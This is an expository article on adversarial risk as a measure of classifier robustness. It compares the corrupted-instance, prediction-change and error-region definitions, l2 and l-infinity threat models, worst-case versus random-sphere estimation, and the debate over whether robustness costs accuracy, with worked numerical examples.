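# Adversarial risk as a measure of model robustness: its definitions, its estimation from random points on a sphere, and the l2 norm

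## Classifiers, error rates and small changes to inputs

Adversarial risk is the probability that some small change, no larger than a fixed limit, makes a classifier fail on an input drawn at random from its data. Machine learning researchers use it to measure robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working when something disturbs its inputs. The usual measure of a classifier, its error rate, counts only mistakes on unchanged inputs, while adversarial risk also counts inputs that the classifier gets right but would get wrong after such a change. Adversarial risk has several competing definitions, and computing it exactly is usually infeasible for a large neural network. Researchers therefore estimate it, either by running attacks that search for a harmful change or by trying random changes and counting how often the classifier fails.

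### A classifier and its error rate

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of d numbers and returns one label from a finite set. For example, a classifier for the standard CIFAR-10 dataset assigns each photograph to one of ten classes, such as airplane, cat or truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels wide and high. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. One step of brightness is then 1/255, about 0.004, which is why limits on the size of a change often appear as fractions like 8/255.

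A picture of a frog can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary.

To say how good the classifier is, write X for an image drawn at random from whatever source the images come from, and l(X) for its true label. The misclassification risk is

R = P(f(X) ≠ l(X)),

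the probability that the classifier's label differs from the true one. The notation is that of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2020), in *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk*. Nobody knows the full distribution of photographs, so R has to come from a sample. CIFAR-10 sets aside 10,000 test images, 1,000 from each class, for this purpose. A classifier that mislabels 500 of them has an estimated risk of 5%.

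The average over a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the risk, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. It is also precise. If the true risk is 5% and the test set has 10,000 examples, the typical deviation of the estimate is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000, or about 0.2 percentage points. This calculation does not involve the dimension d, so random sampling estimates this kind of average as easily in 3,072 dimensions as in two.

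By this measure, CIFAR-10 is close to a solved problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 99.50% as the best accuracy of any ordinary model, which is 50 mistakes in 10,000 images. However, that figure is for unmodified test images and does not show how the same model classifies an image that differs from one of them by a few steps of brightness.

### Where adversarial examples come from

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a model gives the wrong output. The alteration can be too small for a person to see.

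The modern study of the subject starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They questioned the assumption, implicit in much work on image recognition, that a network which labels a photograph correctly will also correctly label any imperceptibly different image. To test this, they took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length that makes the classifier give x + r that label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to find, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine that uses the network's loss (the quantity that training reduces).

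The search succeeded for every network and image tested. One illustration shows altered photographs, all of which AlexNet, a well-known image recognition network of the time, labels as an ostrich.

The altered images also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other. They then took the adversarial examples built for one of the first two networks and enlarged each change by about 40%. These examples fooled the other network trained on the same half 98% of the time, and the network trained on the other half 43% of the time. So the weak points are not just accidents of a particular training run, although the effect weakens as networks differ more from the original.

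Recent papers still credit this work with the discovery; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) calls it the first empirical observation of the phenomenon. That seems fair for deep networks but is wrong for machine learning in general, and Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a common misconception. They trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits to a spam email could get it past a linear filter without making it much harder to read. In parallel with the deep-network work, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2013) presented a gradient-based method for evading classifiers and used it to assess the security of several widely used algorithms.

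### Norms, balls and spheres

"Slightly altered" needs a number, and a norm supplies one. A norm is a rule that assigns a size to a change. Write δ for the change, a list of d numbers to add to the input. Two norms dominate the field:

- The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, max |δᵢ|.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, (0.50, 0.50), and someone changes them to (0.53, 0.54). The change is δ = (0.03, 0.04). Its l2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its l-infinity norm is 0.04, the larger of the two entries.

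The limit on the size of a change is usually written ε (epsilon) and called the radius or budget. With ε = 0.045, the change above is allowed as an attack under the l-infinity norm, where its size is 0.04, but not under the l2 norm, where its size is 0.05.

The ball is the set of all points within ε of the original input. In two dimensions, the l2 ball is a disc of radius 0.045 and the l-infinity ball is a square 0.09 wide, both centred on the input. The sphere contains only the points at distance exactly ε, which form the circle around the disc or the outline of the square. The disc fits inside the square and touches it at four points. The change (0.045, 0.045) reaches a corner of the square and has Euclidean length 0.064, so it is well outside the disc.

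The mismatch between the l2 and l-infinity norms is large in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every number in the image by that amount, which produces a change with an l2 norm of about 1.74. That is more than three times a common l2 limit of 0.5. But the l2 limit lets an attacker change a single number by 0.5, about sixteen times what the l-infinity limit allows, so neither ball contains the other.

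### Why a robustness figure needs a norm and a radius

A threat model specifies which changes to an input are allowed. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) formally defines it as a pair, a function that measures the size of a change and a threshold ε. The term is broader in security work, where Biggio and Roli include the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and capability. A norm and radius describe only the capability. The narrow definition is enough for measuring adversarial risk, which depends on whether a harmful change exists within the threshold, regardless of who might find it.

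Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. If the claim sets no limit on the change, an attacker can replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck. If it covers only "small" changes without defining "small", its defender can call any successful attack too big. They concede that norm-bounded changes match real attacks poorly, since a real attacker has no reason to keep changes within a Euclidean limit. They defend using them on the grounds that a model that fails against these changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

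The choice of norm and radius also determines which model looks best. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) tests five small networks, trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods, against attacks at three l-infinity radii. The table gives the share of test images on which each network failed.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
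|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Training with a robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin regularisation plus adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms at once | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training performs best at a radius of 1/255 but worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. A researcher who reported only one of these radii could honestly reach either conclusion. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 publications on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for a single radius.

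Changing the norm can also reverse a ranking. In the same experiments, one margin-regularised network had a lower error rate than another at an l-infinity radius of 2/255 but a higher one at an l2 radius of 0.1, and both radii are typical choices. The networks have only two convolutional layers, which is tiny by current standards, and the error rates come from attacks, so the true rates may be higher. Reversals can occur with other classifiers too. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint sets of radii, one can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower error rate at every radius in one set and the higher error rate at every radius in the other.

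The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 correctly labels 93.6% of the unaltered test images. It correctly labels 75.28% after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, has altered them. Its estimated misclassification risk is therefore 6.4%, and its failure rate under attack is about 24.7%. When failure means a wrong label, the failure rate under the worst allowed change can't be lower than the misclassification risk, because leaving the image unchanged is allowed.

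The average accuracy under attack is 53.44% across all 98 robust models in that category, and 76.36% for the 20 models tested against l2 changes of 0.5. The higher figure is not evidence that the field is better at l2 robustness, because the two lists contain different models and Bunzel regards the l2 budget of 0.5 as the weaker threat.

### Worst-case and average questions

Even with the norm and the radius settled, two quite different questions remain open about an input x. One is whether *any* allowed change makes the classifier fail. This is the worst-case question, and its answer for a given input is yes or no. The other is *how often* a random allowed change makes the classifier fail. This is the average question, and its answer is a fraction between 0 and 1. Taking "fail" to mean that the prediction changes (other meanings exist, and they matter), the two answers are

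worst(x) = 1 if f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for at least one δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise;

average(x) = P(f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)), with δ drawn at random from the allowed changes.

The average over random perturbations depends on the distribution they are drawn from, so two people can agree on the norm and radius and still get different averages. The worst case depends only on the budget. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) makes the choice of distribution explicit by adding to the budget a noise distribution that puts no probability outside it.

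Suppose that, within the budget, the classifier changes its prediction for the image with two pixel values only on a 3.6-degree slice of the circle around it. The image counts as a failure in the worst case, because an allowed change causes an error. The average failure rate, for points drawn evenly from the circle, is 3.6/360, or 1%. If every image in a test set had such a slice, the worst-case failure rate over the test set would be 100% and the average rate 1%. The definitions don't limit this gap, since the worst-case rate would still be 100% if the slice were a millionth as wide.

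The average error rate under random changes can never exceed the worst-case error rate, because any random change that causes failure is itself an allowed change that causes failure. A high average therefore implies a high worst-case rate, but the worst-case rate can still be high when the average is low.

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise in the same experiment with the two halves of MNIST. One of their networks had an ordinary test error of 2%. Adversarial examples built for it, with a typical change of 0.062 per pixel, raised its error to 100%, while Gaussian noise of almost the same size, 0.06 per pixel, gave an error of 2.2%. At a size of 0.1, the adversarial changes still produced an error of 100% and the noise 2.6%. The network would have looked almost perfectly stable in a test that used only noise. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples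 as "pockets" of low probability that random sampling around an image will rarely hit, though they did not know how common the pockets were.

Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so random testing cannot realistically distinguish this system from one that never fails. They note that average-case robustness can often be evaluated by taking the mean over a few hundred or a few thousand random samples, but that this does not work for the worst case. The 10,000 test images were enough to estimate the misclassification risk because that risk is an average, whereas the worst case within a ball depends on its single most harmful point, even if harmful points fill very little of the ball.

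Whether to measure the average or the worst case depends on where the changes come from. When a spammer or a fraudster picks the change, the average is nearly irrelevant, because attackers don't choose at random. Uesato and colleagues add that the worst case also matters when a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable, even if there is no attacker. For unintentional disturbances, such as sensor noise, the average may be more useful. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) takes that view and interprets the probability as a long-run frequency, the share of random disturbances that would leave the predicted label unchanged if one kept drawing them forever.

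Using an average to measure the worst case causes problems. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues define adversarial risk by whether the classifier fails on at least one point in the ball around an image. They then propose to approximate it by drawing 1,000 random points from the sphere around each image and averaging the number of changed predictions.

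## Three definitions of adversarial risk

A classifier fails under an allowed change to its input when its new prediction differs from the answer it should give. Researchers define that answer in three ways, and on some data the same classifier has an adversarial risk of 100% under one definition and zero under another.

### What the new prediction is compared with

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by the label that each one compares with the new prediction. With f, l and X as before, write B_ε(X) for the ball of radius ε around X. The three risks are:

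- Corrupted-instance risk: R_CI(ε) = P(some x′ in B_ε(X) has f(x′) ≠ l(X)). The new prediction has to match the true label of the original input.
- Prediction-change risk: R_PC(ε) = P(some x′ in B_ε(X) has f(x′) ≠ f(X)). The new prediction has to match the old prediction.
- Error-region risk: R_ER(ε) = P(some x′ in B_ε(X) has f(x′) ≠ l(x′)). The new prediction has to match the true label of the changed input.

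The corrupted-instance definition is so named because the classifier must predict the label of X from a corrupted copy. The error region is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so error-region risk is the probability that X lies within ε of that set. None of the three risks decreases as ε grows. At ε = 0 the ball contains only X, so the corrupted-instance and error-region risks equal the misclassification risk R, and the prediction-change risk is zero.

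Diochnos and colleagues place Szegedy's original work on adversarial examples under the prediction-change definition, along with a 2018 paper by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi. They find the corrupted-instance definition in learning theory papers from 2015 and in the work of Madry and colleagues on training with attacked images. Gilmer and colleagues used the error-region definition implicitly when they studied data spread over spheres. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) also adopts it, for general theorems about the limits of robustness.

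Image benchmarks now use the corrupted-instance definition. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives the usual formulation, in which robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the network outputs the original correct label everywhere in the ball. This share equals one minus the corrupted-instance risk. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that many papers never state which definition they use, then adopts the corrupted-instance one.

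### A worked example

Suppose that the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true label is 1 for inputs of at least 0.5 and 0 for the rest. The classifier outputs 1 only for inputs of at least 0.6. The budget is ε = 0.05.

The classifier is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6, so its misclassification risk is 0.10. The other three figures are as follows.

- Prediction-change risk is 0.10. A change of at most 0.05 can carry an input across 0.6 only if it starts between 0.55 and 0.65.
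- Corrupted-instance risk is 0.15. Inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 fail with no change at all. Inputs between 0.6 and 0.65 correctly get the label 1, but a small move to the left turns that into 0. Inputs below 0.5 are safe, because they would have to reach 0.6 before the classifier gave them the wrong label.
- Error-region risk is 0.20. The error region runs from 0.5 to 0.6, and every input between 0.45 and 0.65 is within 0.05 of it.

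The error-region and corrupted-instance risks differ because of the inputs between 0.45 and 0.5. For example, moving 0.48 to 0.52 changes the true label from 0 to 1, but the classifier still outputs 0. This output is wrong for 0.52, so it counts towards error-region risk. It does not count towards corrupted-instance risk, because 0 is the correct label for the original input, 0.48.

### When the definitions agree

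The three risks are equal under two assumptions, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness and truth proximity. Initial correctness means that the classifier is right on every original input, so f(X) = l(X) and prediction-change risk equals corrupted-instance risk. Truth proximity means that no allowed change alters the true label, so l(x′) = l(X) and corrupted-instance risk equals error-region risk.

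The worked example violates both assumptions. They hold if we remove all inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 and spread the data evenly over the rest. The classifier is then right on every input, and no input lies within 0.05 of the true threshold. Under every definition, the only failures are the inputs between 0.6 and 0.65, which make up 0.05/0.8 = 6.25% of the data.

Truth proximity is plausible for photographs and tiny changes, since a person would give the altered picture the same label. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) therefore concludes that the three definitions tend to be nearly equivalent. Initial correctness never holds exactly for a real classifier, but the effect is limited, as a short argument shows.

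### How far prediction-change and corrupted-instance risk can differ

For any classifier, data and budget,

R_PC(ε) ≤ R_CI(ε) ≤ R + R_PC(ε).

For the left-hand inequality, suppose X is a prediction-change failure, meaning that f(x′) ≠ f(X) for some x′ in the ball around X. If the classifier is wrong on X, then X is also a corrupted-instance failure, because X belongs to its own ball. If the classifier is right on X, then f(x′) ≠ f(X) = l(X), so X is again a corrupted-instance failure. Every prediction-change failure is therefore a corrupted-instance failure.

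To prove the right-hand inequality, suppose X is a corrupted-instance failure, meaning that f(x′) ≠ l(X) for some x′ in the ball. Either the classifier is wrong on X, which happens with probability R, or it is right on X, so f(x′) ≠ l(X) = f(X) and X is a prediction-change failure. The corrupted-instance risk is therefore at most R plus the prediction-change risk.

In the worked example, the corrupted-instance risk is 0.15, between the lower bound of 0.10 and the upper bound of 0.20. It is below the upper bound because inputs between 0.55 and 0.6 are both misclassified and easy to flip, so the sum in that bound counts them twice.

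*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk*, the 2020 paper that introduced the sphere estimate, reports the error rate under attack, which approximates corrupted-instance risk, and a count of changed predictions at random points, which is meant to approximate prediction-change risk. By the inequality, the two true risks differ by at most the misclassification risk. For a model with a 5% error rate, the choice of definition therefore accounts for at most five percentage points of any gap between the two reported figures, and the rest must come from the methods of estimation.

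Error-region risk was the largest of the three in the worked example, but it can also be the smallest.

### Prediction-change risk as a distribution of margins

The margin m(x) of an input is its distance to the nearest point that gets a different prediction. The ball of radius ε around x contains such a point exactly when m(x) ≤ ε. Therefore

R_PC(ε) = P(m(X) ≤ ε).

(There is one technical exception. If the region with the other prediction does not include its own edge, an input with a margin of exactly ε has no flipping point in the ball. This matters only when such inputs have positive probability.)

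The prediction-change risk, as a function of ε, is thus the cumulative distribution function of the margin. The margins of the test inputs therefore determine the estimated risk at every ε. If four test inputs have margins of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5, the estimated risk is 50% at ε = 0.5 and 75% at ε = 1. Corrupted-instance risk has the same form if every misclassified input gets a margin of zero, as does error-region risk if the distance to the error region replaces the margin.

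Some papers report the average distance instead of a risk. Mahloujifar and colleagues define prediction-change robustness as the expected distance to a point with a different prediction, which is the mean margin. It equals the area between the risk curve and 1:

E[m(X)] = ∫ (1 − R_PC(ε)) dε, taken from ε = 0 to infinity.

The mean margin doesn't determine the risk at any particular ε. If every input has a margin of 1, the mean is 1 and the risk at ε = 0.5 is zero. If half the inputs have a margin of 0.1 and half have 1.9, the mean is still 1 but the risk at ε = 0.5 is 50%. In the worked example, the margin of x is |x − 0.6| and its mean is 0.26, more than five times the budget, yet a tenth of the inputs are within the budget of the threshold.

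### Hard cases for each definition

Adding two extreme classifiers to the worked example shows the weaknesses of each definition. One has its threshold at 0.5 and is always right, and the other outputs 1 for every input.

| Classifier | Misclassification | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Threshold at 0.5 (always right) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
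| Always outputs 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A constant classifier has a prediction-change risk of zero at every budget, because its prediction never changes. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has zero prediction-change risk but is wrong on 90% of the test images. Mahloujifar and colleagues exclude constant classifiers when they define robustness as a distance, since there is no differently labelled point to measure a distance to. Excluding them doesn't solve the problem for classifiers that are nearly constant. It is sensible to report prediction-change risk together with the ordinary error rate.

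The opposite problem arises with the classifier that is always right. Its prediction changes at 0.5, as it should, but the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both count the inputs between 0.45 and 0.55 as failures. Only the error-region definition gives it a risk of zero, and it does so at any budget. Diochnos and colleagues treat this as a strong point in favour of the error-region definition, and it is hard to disagree in principle, because an attacker cannot find a mistake in a classifier that never makes one.

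Prediction-change risk requires no labels, so researchers can study it on unlabelled photographs. Corrupted-instance risk requires one label per test input, which a benchmark supplies. Error-region risk is harder to measure because it requires the true label of every changed input that an attack might produce, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* rejects it as typically impossible to measure for that reason. Researchers do have these labels in synthetic problems, where they wrote the labelling rule, and can otherwise get them at some expense by having people look at the altered images.

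Diochnos and colleagues answer that the definition of adversarial risk is separate from the methods of computing it. They define adversarial risk as error-region risk and treat corrupted-instance and prediction-change risk as ways to approximate it when the labels of the changed inputs are unknown. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* similarly describes those two formulas as better interpreted as approximations than as definitions. The sphere estimate therefore approximates a quantity that is itself an approximation of error-region risk.

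### A case where the definitions disagree badly

In the example on the interval, the three risks differ by at most a factor of two. Diochnos and colleagues found a larger gap in a natural learning problem, that of learning monotone conjunctions. A monotone conjunction takes a string of n bits and outputs "yes" only if every bit on a certain list equals 1. They drew the strings uniformly at random and measured the size of a change to a string by the number of flipped bits.

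The experiments used strings of 100 bits and trained FIND-S, a textbook algorithm, on 7,232 examples. FIND-S begins with all 100 bits on its checklist and removes any bit that equals 0 in a training example labelled "yes". If the true checklist has 20 bits, a random string satisfies it with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so the training set almost never contains a "yes" and FIND-S almost always keeps all 100 bits. By the ordinary measure the resulting classifier is excellent, because it is wrong on only about one random string in a million.

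For each definition, Diochnos and colleagues computed the robustness, which is the average number of bits that must be flipped to cause a failure. Under prediction change, the formula is |f|/2 + 2^(−|f|), where |f| is the length of the learned checklist. That gives 50 flips, because about half of the checklist's 100 bits are 0 in a random string and all of them must become 1 before the classifier outputs "yes". The corrupted-instance definition gives almost the same figure. Under the error-region definition, robustness is about half the length of the shorter checklist, or 10 flips. An attacker needs to flip only the bits on the true checklist that are 0, because the right answer is then "yes" while the classifier still answers "no".

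The risks differ even more. The theorems imply that with a budget of 21 flips the error-region risk is exactly 1. The corresponding formulas give a prediction-change risk of about two in a billion at the same budget, and a corrupted-instance risk of about one in a million, nearly all of it from strings that the classifier already got wrong before any flips.

The perfect classifier's risk was too high near its threshold because its prediction correctly changed. The risk of FIND-S is far too low because its prediction stays the same when it should change, and a definition that doesn't use the true label of the changed input can't detect that error.

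How much this matters elsewhere depends on the data and the learner. Strings of bits with a short checklist violate truth proximity about as badly as possible, since a few flips often change the right answer. When Diochnos and colleagues replaced FIND-S with an algorithm that keeps its checklist to at most eight bits under their settings, the three measures almost coincided for true checklists of 20 bits or more. They concluded that general theory should use error-region risk by default, but accepted that the other measures may match it in particular settings, such as image classification under a small budget.

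### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Models trained to resist attacks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. In Bunzel's survey, the most robust l-infinity model is about six percentage points less accurate on them than the best ordinary model. Whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable depends partly on how adversarial risk is defined.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a corrupted-instance loss and construct data for which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of their average gives the right label more than 99% of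 the time once η is at least 3/√d.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η can shift each weak feature by 2η against the label, giving it the distribution it has in the opposite class. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each shift is 0.06, which is small next to the strong feature's value of ±1. After the attack, a typical input, whose strong feature agrees with its label, looks exactly like an unattacked input from the opposite class whose strong feature disagrees with its label. A classifier that labels the unattacked input correctly must therefore mislabel the attacked one.

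Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with an overall error of δ errs on at most a fraction δ/0.05 = 20δ of them. It can therefore classify correctly under attack at most a fraction 20δ of the typical inputs, which are 95% of the data. The remaining 5% don't raise this bound, so its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, while one that uses only the strong feature has a standard and robust accuracy of 95%.

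Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity. What they call robust error is the corrupted-instance risk, and it splits exactly into two parts:

R_CI(ε) = R + P(the classifier is right on X, but X is within ε of the decision boundary).

They call R the natural error and the other term the boundary error. In the worked example, the natural error is 0.10 and the boundary error is 0.05, which comes from the inputs between 0.6 and 0.65. For Bunzel's most robust l-infinity model, subtracting the natural error from the failure rate under attack gives a boundary error of at least 18.3%. Most of the model's failures under attack are therefore on images that it labels correctly when they are unaltered.

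TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this identity, minimises the sum of two losses. The first measures the difference between the prediction and the true label. The second, a prediction-change loss, measures the difference between the predictions on the original input and on the most harmful altered input. An adjustable weight controls the trade-off between accuracy and a smoother classifier.

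They also give an example of data where the two goals conflict completely. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes of width ε. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives each input its most probable label, makes no mistakes here. But every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its corrupted-instance risk is 100%. A classifier that always outputs 1 has a risk of only 50%, so it counts as more "robust". The error-region definition reverses this ranking. The Bayes-optimal classifier has a risk of zero, and the constant one has a risk of 100%, because every input is within ε of a stripe that it gets wrong.

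### The objection that the trade-off comes from the definition

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that such results rest on an inexact definition. The corrupted-instance risk assumes that the label stays the same throughout the ball. If two nearby points have different labels, an accurate classifier must change its prediction between them, and this definition counts the correct change as a failure.

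Suggala and colleagues' replacement definition adds a reference classifier g, such as human vision. A change δ is adversarial for f only if f agrees with g on the original input, g gives the changed input the same label as the original, and f gives the changed input a different label. With the true labelling as g, the adversarial risk in the worked example is 0.05, because only inputs between 0.6 and 0.65 have such a change. Inputs that f already misclassifies count towards the ordinary risk R. Suggala and colleagues minimise R + λR_adv, where R_adv is the new adversarial risk and λ is a weight.

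If g is Bayes-optimal, there is no trade-off between R and R_adv. A classifier that copies g has the lowest possible R, and its R_adv is zero because any change to the input that preserves g's label also preserves the copy's prediction. The copy minimises both terms, so for every λ, every minimiser of the sum is Bayes-optimal.

They show that the usual definition gives the same result if a Bayes-optimal rule has zero prediction-change risk at ε, meaning that its label almost never changes within ε of an input. If no Bayes-optimal rule meets this condition, then beyond some value of λ the minimiser is no longer Bayes-optimal and accuracy falls.

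They checked this on artificial data made of two squares, each one unit from the best dividing line, with 30% of the labels flipped at random. The trained linear classifier's error stayed at the unavoidable 30% for l-infinity budgets up to 1, but could rise for larger budgets when λ was large.

The stripes violate the condition everywhere, so the 100% risk of a flawless classifier is an artefact of the definition. In Tsipras's example, the conflict depends on the choice of reference. With η = 3/√d, the attack shifts the weak features so far that the Bayes-optimal classifier also changes its prediction on nearly every input. If that classifier is the reference, the changes aren't adversarial and the conflict disappears. But a person might look only at the strong feature and see no difference. If the person is the reference, then g is less accurate than the Bayes-optimal rule, and for such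 a g Suggala and colleagues find a trade-off governed by λ. Tsipras and colleagues also note that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use brittle features that people ignore.

The two papers are mathematically consistent but differ over whose judgement decides that a label has stayed the same. For real photographs, the remaining empirical question is whether the ball contains patterns that predict the label well but that people don't see. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies by Sharif and colleagues suggesting that CIFAR-10 fails the Suggala condition at an l-infinity budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. Suggala and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition holds at the usual budgets.

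Under the new definition, a classifier can have both low error and low adversarial risk, but low error does not guarantee low adversarial risk, so ordinary training is still not safe. Suggala and colleagues construct a classifier whose error is within two percentage points of the best possible but whose adversarial risk, by their definition, is at least 95%.

Some measurements of robustness conflict because they use different definitions. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and finds that the more accurate models tolerate only smaller changes to an image. Its fitted curve for the l-infinity norm drops from a distance of about 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. The paper attributes an earlier study's different conclusion to a different definition of robustness.

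### Definitions since 2025

Recent work has mostly kept the three definitions and changed details. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* follows Suggala and colleagues in requiring that an adversarial change leave the true label alone, so a classifier that always gives the true label has no adversarial changes. Unlike Suggala's definition, it counts the zero change as adversarial if the classifier is wrong on the original input. In the worked example, the risk is 0.15 under this definition and 0.05 under Suggala's. The constant classifier has a risk of 0.50 under this definition and zero under Suggala's, so Suggala's figure, like prediction-change risk, can only be interpreted alongside the error rate.

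*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that if two neighbouring points get different predictions, it isn't obvious which one is adversarial, since each is a small change away from the other. The paper still uses the usual definition. The ambiguity doesn't affect prediction-change risk, which counts both points as failures without deciding which is wrong.

In regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a label, the prediction on the changed input can be compared with the true regression function or with the observed outcome, which includes random noise. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) uses the true function, whereas other work uses the observed outcome. For absolute errors, the risk against the observed outcome exceeds the risk against the true function by at most the average size of the noise. Similarly, for classifiers, the gap between two definitions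 is at most an error that does not depend on the attacker.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) extends all three definitions to quantum learning and gives each its own distance-based robustness. *Robust Alignment* (2026) changes the risk for training. It treats groups of training inputs separately and shrinks the perturbation for some of them by a preset factor, to try to better balance accuracy and robustness. This risk doesn't use the same ε for all inputs, so its value isn't comparable with a corrupted-instance risk at the full ε.

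*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) again questions whether robustness has to reduce accuracy. One of the earlier explanations it cites, by Nakkiran, does not depend on the definition of risk. Nakkiran attributes the loss of accuracy to models that are too simple to be robust and accurate at once.

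## Measuring the size of a change with the l2 norm

All three definitions of adversarial risk refer to a ball around the input, and the norm determines the shape of that ball. Under the l2 norm, any two changes of the same Euclidean length count as equally large. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of length 0.5 could be a shift of about 2.3 grey levels in all 3,072 numbers or a jump of 127.5 levels in a single number, where a grey level is one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The l2 norm also ignores where the changed pixels are, so a change that draws a line across the picture has the same length as one that scatters the same values at random.

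These are odd assumptions for a measure of visible change. Researchers accept them partly out of habit and partly because the l2 norm makes the mathematics easy.

### No preferred direction

Rotating a change does not affect its l2 norm. If we rotate the earlier example, (0.03, 0.04), until it lies along the first axis, it becomes (0.05, 0). Its l2 norm is still 0.05, but its l-infinity norm rises from 0.04 to 0.05.

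Rotation preserves the l2 norm, and some common ways of rewriting an image are rotations in 3,072 dimensions. One example is the properly scaled cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of smooth and fine patterns instead of a list of pixels. An l2 budget of 0.5 on the pixels is therefore also an l2 budget of 0.5 on the strengths of those patterns. An l-infinity budget does not carry over in this way because it depends on the pixel grid.

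The symmetry of the l2 norm also makes it easy to draw random changes of a fixed size, by drawing a Gaussian random number for each coordinate and rescaling the resulting vector to length ε. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) notes that the resulting points are exactly uniform on the sphere for l2 but only approximately uniform for other norms.

### The distance to a flat boundary

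Take a classifier with two labels that computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and w·x is the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. It outputs one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero, and the l2 distance from x to it is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

A change δ reaches the boundary only if w·δ cancels the score w·x + b, so |w·δ| = |w·x + b|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖ ‖δ‖. The length of δ is therefore at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, and a change that reaches the boundary by moving parallel to w has this minimum length.

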